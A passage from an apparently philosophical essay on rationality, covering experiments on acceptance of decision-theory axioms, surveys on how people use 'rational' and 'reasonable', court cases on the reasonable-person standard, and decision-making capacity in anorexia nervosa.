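Herweg and colleagues report that Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball criticised Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment on the grounds that most people will agree to a tidy general principle if nobody mentions a case in which they would want to break it. The pictures of coloured circles gave people no hint that they might later regret following an axiom. Comparison with their absurd opposites may also have made the axioms look better.

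The instructions may have helped too. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants a practice rule that anyone who prefers black to grey should also prefer a mixture of the two to plain grey, and told them that "many people would find this to be a desirable rule". The rule follows from independence, though it wasn't itself one of the six axioms. But the researchers also explained why another practice rule was a bad one, and told participants that there were no right or wrong answers.

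Participants may also accept an axiom because it is convenient. In another version of the experiment, they had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves. They then accepted more of the axioms but also more of their opposites, so some of them must have accepted rules to save the dollar rather than because they approved of them.

The Bonn experiment gives some idea of how much presentation matters. Participants decided about the axioms before they saw any lotteries, so the lotteries can't be the reason fewer people accepted the axioms. The difference could come from the missing opposites, the new name, the more detailed pictures or the students. Some of the axioms also differed slightly. For instance, the Bonn consistency axiom covered any two lotteries with the same chances of the same prizes, which is more demanding than giving the same answer twice.

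The Bonn experiment could have pushed people in the other direction, because Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that might make people worry about regret. They checked this with another 112 participants, who saw only a plain list of prizes and chances for each lottery. Nobody violated dominance any more, since the better lottery was now easy to spot. For the other three axioms, most of the violations they could classify were still intentional.

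Evidence for independence also comes from an experiment that didn't ask people to accept a rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball gave people the same choice in two different forms, then showed them both forms together. On average, people revised their answers in the direction that independence requires. This suggests that the axiom has some appeal of its own, even if presenting it as a rule exaggerates that appeal.

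### What agreement can establish

Suppose a woman accepts transitivity, makes three choices that form a cycle, and changes one of them when she sees the problem. She has broken a rule she accepts, and she agrees that she has. A friend could fairly criticise her first choices and warn her about similar ones without imposing an outside standard. Experiments of this kind can show that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

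These experiments can't so easily show what a person wanted all along, because someone who revises a choice may be forming a new preference rather than uncovering an old one. Dietrich and colleagues connect Savage's change of mind with the claims of some behavioural economists, who think they can identify the hidden preferences of people who violate the axioms. But Humphrey and Kruse's participants revised their choices in both directions, and it seems unlikely that each argument happened to reach only the people who had secretly agreed with it.

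Agreeing with a rule also doesn't make it correct. Half of the people in Bayle and colleagues' online experiment accepted a rule that nobody would defend, and the 1874 textbook's author accepted the gambler's fallacy. We can check his rule independently by throwing a die many times. The numbers that are "due" come up no more often than the others, so the rule doesn't do what he wanted it to do. Likewise, a person can count bank tellers and see that the feminist ones never outnumber the whole group.

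Independence is harder to check. Allais and Savage could agree about every probability and every prize and still disagree about whether certainty should matter for its own sake, and throwing dice wouldn't settle the disagreement. People's considered judgments are therefore better evidence about the axioms of preference than about the rules of probability, because there is less other evidence to weigh against them. These judgments still aren't conclusive, and a defender of Savage can point out that people who make Allais's choices may end up paying fees to get back to where they started.

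Reflection is only good evidence if people understand what they are accepting or rejecting. Nielsen and Rehbeck admit that they can't reliably tell people who reject an axiom from people who don't understand it. A better experiment might ask participants to apply each axiom to a new example before asking whether they accept it. If Gilboa's B failed to apply the independence axiom correctly, we would learn very little about it from his refusal to change his choices.

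## Surveys and court cases on "rational" and "reasonable"

The researchers who tested people on the axioms asked which rules they wanted to follow, not what they mean by "rational". If a definition is meant to capture the ordinary word, we need to know how people use it. People often say "reasonable" where philosophers would say "rational". Courts have had to decide whether an act can be reasonable just because it seemed so to the person who did it.

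### How people use the two words

In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) asked 239 online workers to name the first three characteristics that came to mind for people who behave rationally, and for people who behave reasonably. "Reasonable" was among the most common descriptions of rational people, and vice versa, and participants described both as thoughtful, calm and intelligent. But they more often called rational people logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people honest, kind and fair. In a second survey, 241 people thought a rational person would search through all the options for the best one, while a reasonable person would accept one that was good enough.

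The researchers also looked at the nouns that most often follow "rational" and "reasonable" in news stories, American soap operas and US Supreme Court opinions. Coders marked a noun as "individual" if it concerned personal attributes or benefits, and as "contextual" if it concerned other people or changing circumstances, as "precaution" does. A noun could be both.

| Source | Individual, after "rational" | Individual, after "reasonable" | Contextual, after "rational" | Contextual, after "reasonable" |
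| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 33% | 6% | 4% | 40% |
| Soap operas | 36% | 23% | 10% | 28% |
| Supreme Court | 89% | 38% | 43% | 72% |

Some of these differences may come from set phrases used by economists and lawyers. The soap operas are the best check on this. In them, the difference in individual nouns was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in contextual nouns was clearer. The researchers also found both differences in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian.

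News writers were also more likely to put "the" before phrases like "rational thing to do", and much more likely to put "a" before the same phrases with "reasonable". Grossmann and colleagues infer that people expect a problem to have one rational answer but several reasonable ones. If they are right, ordinary speakers are closer to permissivism about "reasonable" than about "rational", though a few stock phrases could produce the same pattern.

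Most of the other studies used economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player divides $10 with a stranger, who has to accept the division. Participants expected a reasonable person to share 7 to 20 percent more than a rational person, depending on the study. The difference remained when 986 people each saw only one of the words, which suggests that it didn't arise only because seeing both words led people to look for a contrast.

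In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Of 387 people, 303 expected a reasonable player to cooperate, and 190 expected a rational player to. Participants didn't use "reasonable" to mean just "kind". When one player had cooperated and the other had defected, they thought it more rational and more reasonable, though not kind, for the first player to defect next time. Participants also tended to want a rational agent to represent them and a reasonable one to represent the other side.

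The researchers repeated two of the tasks with about 600 people in Pakistan. Street merchants and rural people who lived mostly by barter both expected reasonable people to share more than rational ones. Among bankers, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Grossmann and colleagues suggest that people who seem irrational to economists may be trying to be reasonable. That is possible, but prompting people to think about rational or reasonable behavior doesn't change their choices much. In one experiment, 1,116 people recalled an occasion when someone had acted either rationally or reasonably. Those who recalled a reasonable act then offered an average of $4.28 out of $10, compared with $3.96 among those who recalled a rational one.

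A later project tested whether people simply think of rational judgement as careful and reasonable judgement as emotional. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,130 English speakers and 697 Mandarin speakers in China, and found that people regard both as deliberate. Participants preferred rational people for jobs with clear rules and well-defined problems, and reasonable people for jobs that involve interpretation. Igor Grossmann led both projects, so the second isn't a fully independent check on the first.

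### What usage can settle

Surveys can be evidence against a definition meant to report what people ordinarily mean. Ludwig von Mises called all action rational, but participants in these studies rated some players' moves as less rational than others. They didn't know what the players thought of their own moves, so they weren't using "rational" to mean "rational in the player's own opinion".

Usage fits instrumentalism better, because people associate "rational" with pursuing one's own aims. But participants seem to have assumed that a rational player's aim was to get money. If someone cares most about fairness, giving away half of the $10 serves her aim very well, and an instrumentalist should call her rational. The formal theories also allow unselfish preferences. So in ordinary usage, people seem to make an assumption about what a rational person wants that neither instrumentalists nor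 decision theorists make.

Surveys can't show whether a person's final ends are open to criticism. If most people used "healthy" to mean "slim", we would learn how they use the word, but not which bodies work well. We also learn little from these studies about when a belief is rational, because most of them were about choices.

### The farmer's hayrick

In 1835 a farmer called Menlove had a haystack near the edge of his land. Badly stacked hay can heat up until it catches fire, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned him that this might happen. When someone advised him to take the stack down, he said he would "chance it". His stock was insured. He made a chimney through the hay, but it burst into flames, and the fire spread through his barn and stables to his neighbour Vaughan's two cottages.

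Vaughan sued Menlove and won. The trial judge had told the jury that Menlove had to take as much care as a prudent man would have. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), Menlove asked for a new trial. His lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, because lacking "the highest order of intelligence" would be his misfortune and not his fault.

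Chief Justice Tindal answered that people's judgement varies infinitely, so this test would draw "so vague a line as to afford no rule at all". He said liability would be as variable as the length of each person's foot. He thought juries had always managed to apply the standard of a prudent man, and the court refused a new trial.

Tindal's comparison shows why the farmer's test would be hard to use in court, but a person could still fail that test. Feet vary in length, yet a shoemaker can measure one wrongly. Likewise, a man can fall short of his own best judgement, and Menlove may have done so. Another judge took his remark about chancing it to show that he was thinking of his insurance. If so, Menlove judged the danger correctly and decided that he could afford the risk.

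Menlove's test is therefore a subjective-input view that takes a person's abilities as well as his beliefs as inputs. Course notes on *Vaughan v. Menlove* list practical reasons for the law to reject the test, such as the difficulty of proof and the need for predictability and compensation. They add that the prudent man's standard can bind people who are incapable of meeting it.

### Reasonable to Goetz

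Nearly 150 years later, New York courts had to decide whether a man's belief could be reasonable merely because it was reasonable to him. On 22 December 1984, Bernhard Goetz was on a subway train when Troy Canty, one of four youths travelling together, said "give me five dollars". None of the four showed a weapon. Goetz stood up, drew an unlicensed pistol and fired four shots, hitting three of them. He looked around, then shot the fourth, Darryl Cabey, who was apparently sitting on a bench. The bullet severed Cabey's spinal cord and paralysed him.

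Goetz later told the police he was certain none of the youths had a gun, but he was afraid they would maim him. He had bought his first gun in 1981, after being injured in a mugging. He also told the police he had wanted to murder the youths and make them suffer.

New York law allows someone to use deadly force if he "reasonably believes" that he needs it to stop a robbery or an attack with deadly force. The grand jury deciding whether to charge Goetz asked the prosecutor what "reasonably believes" meant. He told the jurors to consider whether Goetz had acted as a reasonable man would in his situation. A judge dismissed most of the charges, partly because of this answer, and a divided appeals court agreed. Its main opinion held that Goetz's beliefs and reactions only had to be "reasonable to him".

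The New York Court of Appeals, in *People v Goetz* (1986), reversed that decision and restored the charges. Chief Judge Wachtler gave three main reasons:

- **The wording.** A belief that is "reasonable to him" is hardly different from a belief that he sincerely holds. New York's legislators had based the law on a model code that required only a belief, and they had added the word "reasonably".
- **The history.** Since 1829, New York had required a reasonable ground for believing that deadly force was necessary, and there was no sign that the legislators wanted to change this.
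- **The consequences.** A purely subjective test would "allow citizens to set their own standards for the permissible use of force". Someone with delusions could kill and go unpunished.

Jurors could still take Goetz's point of view into account. The court said his circumstances included the size and strength of everyone involved, anything he knew about the four youths, and past experiences that might give him a reasonable basis for expecting a robbery. The jurors first had to decide whether he believed he had to shoot, and then whether a reasonable person in those circumstances could have believed it.

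In June 1987 the trial jury acquitted Goetz of attempted murder and assault, and convicted him only of illegally possessing a gun. The jurors may still have followed the Court of Appeals. They may have thought that a reasonable man who had been mugged could have been just as afraid, or that the prosecutor hadn't proved otherwise.

### Putting the jury in the defendant's shoes

Three years before the Goetz decision, another court chose a more subjective test. Janice and Chester Leidholm lived on a farm in North Dakota, and their marriage was marked by drinking and violence. One night in August 1981 they came home from a party and argued. When she tried to call a deputy sheriff, he shoved her away from the phone, and outside the house he repeatedly pushed her to the ground. After they went to bed and he fell asleep, she fetched a butcher's knife and stabbed him to death.

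At her trial for murder, Leidholm argued that she had acted in self-defence after years of abuse. The judge told the jury to ask whether the circumstances would have made reasonably prudent people, "regardless of their sex", believe that she was in danger of death or serious injury. The jury convicted her of manslaughter. The North Dakota Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Leidholm* (1983) that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial.

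The court held that jurors should imagine themselves in the defendant's place, with her physical and psychological characteristics, seeing what she saw and knowing what she knew. If a defendant is a small and timid man, for instance, the jury must consider that. The judges said they chose this test because North Dakota's courts had used it since 1907, they agreed with the 1907 court that it was fairer, and the state's newer criminal code was compatible with it.

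Even this test requires a defendant both to believe honestly that she needs to use force and to have reasonable grounds for that belief, so she can't settle the matter by saying that the belief seemed reasonable to her. Both requirements remain in Law of Self Defense's *North Dakota Pattern Jury Instructions* (2012), current as of 2019. In North Dakota, a defendant who kills because of an honest but unreasonable belief can be guilty of manslaughter or negligent homicide, but not of murder.

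The two courts therefore disagree less than the words "objective" and "subjective" suggest. Both let jurors consider the defendant's body, knowledge and past. North Dakota also lets them consider her temperament and other psychological characteristics, which makes its test difficult to apply. A person with *all* of the defendant's characteristics, including any tendency to panic or to misread other people, would believe what the defendant believed, so every sincere belief would count as reasonable.

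This resembles John Broome's problem that anyone's choices are consistent if the options are described in enough detail. To prevent it, we have to decide which characteristics excuse a belief and which are part of what is wrong with it. Being small seems to be an excuse, since a small person is in more danger from an attacker, while a habit of seeing threats everywhere seems to be part of what is wrong with the belief. Timidity is harder to place, and the North Dakota court didn't explain where to draw the line.

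### From reasonable to rational

Wachtler's first reason applies to rationality as well as to the law, because "rational for him" is just as uninformative if it means only that he approves of what he did. The cases also show that a court can consider what a person knew and had been through without letting him set the standard. On the subjective-input view, we judge rationality the same way.

The other two reasons don't apply to rationality. If New York's legislators had adopted the model code's wording, Goetz would have needed only a sincere belief to defend himself against the most serious charges, but that wouldn't have changed whether his belief was rational. The worry about letting dangerous people go free isn't a reason to call them irrational, because we can punish someone we consider rational.

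Whether Menlove owed compensation is also a separate question from whether he was irrational. If he really was too slow to understand the warnings, we might hesitate to call him irrational, just as we might hesitate over Itzhak Gilboa's B, who couldn't follow the independence axiom. But Vaughan had lost two cottages regardless of what Menlove could understand, so it could still be fair to make Menlove pay for them.

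An act can also be unreasonable without being irrational, especially in ordinary usage. If Menlove left the rick standing because his insurer would cover his own losses, he may have served his own interests well, but he was unreasonable because he risked his neighbour's cottages.

### The right to decide unwisely

The law of negligence and self-defence protects people from others' bad judgement. When a decision mostly affects the person who makes it, the law can leave more room for that person's own ends. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, doctors and courts in England and Wales may not treat someone as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. They must assume she has capacity unless someone shows she lacks it.

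A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to do at least one of the following:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision

Someone who can do all of these has the right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions", according to the official notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*.

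The Act protects people's choices without declaring them rational. A doctor may think a patient is irrational to refuse a simple operation that would save her life, and Bernard Gert would agree if she had no adequate reason. The doctor still has to accept her refusal if she has capacity. People who favour a subjective definition of rationality because they respect other people's choices can therefore respect those choices without adopting the definition.

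### Anorexia

A test of whether someone can understand and weigh information is hard to apply without judging her values when she has anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people restrict their food so severely that they may die. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* describes patients whose intellect may be intact but who have come to value thinness more than life. Some also feel that the disorder is part of who they are.

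Suppose a woman with anorexia understands that she will probably die without treatment, and refuses it because it would make her gain weight. She has considered both outcomes and prefers likely death to weight gain. If she wants most to be thin, she has chosen an effective means to her end, and an instrumentalist can't call her irrational for refusing.

English judges have often dealt with such cases by looking at control instead of values. *Problems of Control* describes a case in which a court found that a woman known as E lacked capacity because her fear of gaining weight "overpowers all other thoughts". In another case, the court relied on evidence that a patient's illness created a compulsion to refuse treatment. This approach works well for patients who want treatment but can't bring themselves to accept it, because they are failing to do what they want.

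Patients sometimes describe a similar conflict among their values. In interviews for *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, one woman, Laura, said she let "food and thinness get in the way" of her great passion. Another, Shauna, said she no longer knew what she really valued. A friend could criticise Laura's refusal of food by appealing to what Laura cares about, but it is less clear what the friend could say to a woman with no such conflict.

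Doctors disagree about how often anorexia takes away decision-making capacity. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed 223 physicians who treat eating disorders. In Japan, 23 percent thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions, compared with 32 percent in the United Kingdom and 35 percent in the United States. In Elzakkers and colleagues' study of 70 women with anorexia, clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* uses these figures to argue against assuming that all such patients lack capacity.

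*First, do no harm* takes a more cautious view. Patients are often good at listing the risks of refusing treatment, but they may not appreciate that those risks apply to them. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that some young patients are clear that they don't want to die but don't believe they are close to death. Like Bernard Williams's man with the petrol, such a patient is wrong about the facts and not only about what to want, so doctors can question her capacity without judging her ends.

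In *The ability to value*, Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) propose a further test for patients who understand the facts. The test is whether they have values, can call on them, can reason with them, and can act on the result. A severely depressed patient who doesn't care whether he lives or dies may fail the first part, even if he can repeat everything his doctor told him. A patient so terrified of needles that he can't consider anything else he cares about may fail the second.

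This test would help with Laura if anorexia keeps her from using values she still has. But a woman who has long valued thinness above her life, and reasons and acts accordingly, would seem to pass all four parts. Under Jennifer Hawkins's proposal, which Harcarik and colleagues reject, doctors could find that this woman lacks capacity if there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own good and she has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Doctors would then have to judge whether thinness is worth dying for.

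Both proposals depend partly on evidence of illness, as the Act does. This protects a healthy monk who fasts to death for his faith, even if his doctors think he is throwing his life away. But *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the objection that assessments of capacity in anorexia can be circular, because assessors infer incapacity from the anorexia itself. To avoid this, doctors need other evidence that the illness has damaged the woman's ability to decide, such as confusion caused by starvation. If their only evidence is that she would rather die than gain weight, they are still judging her final end.
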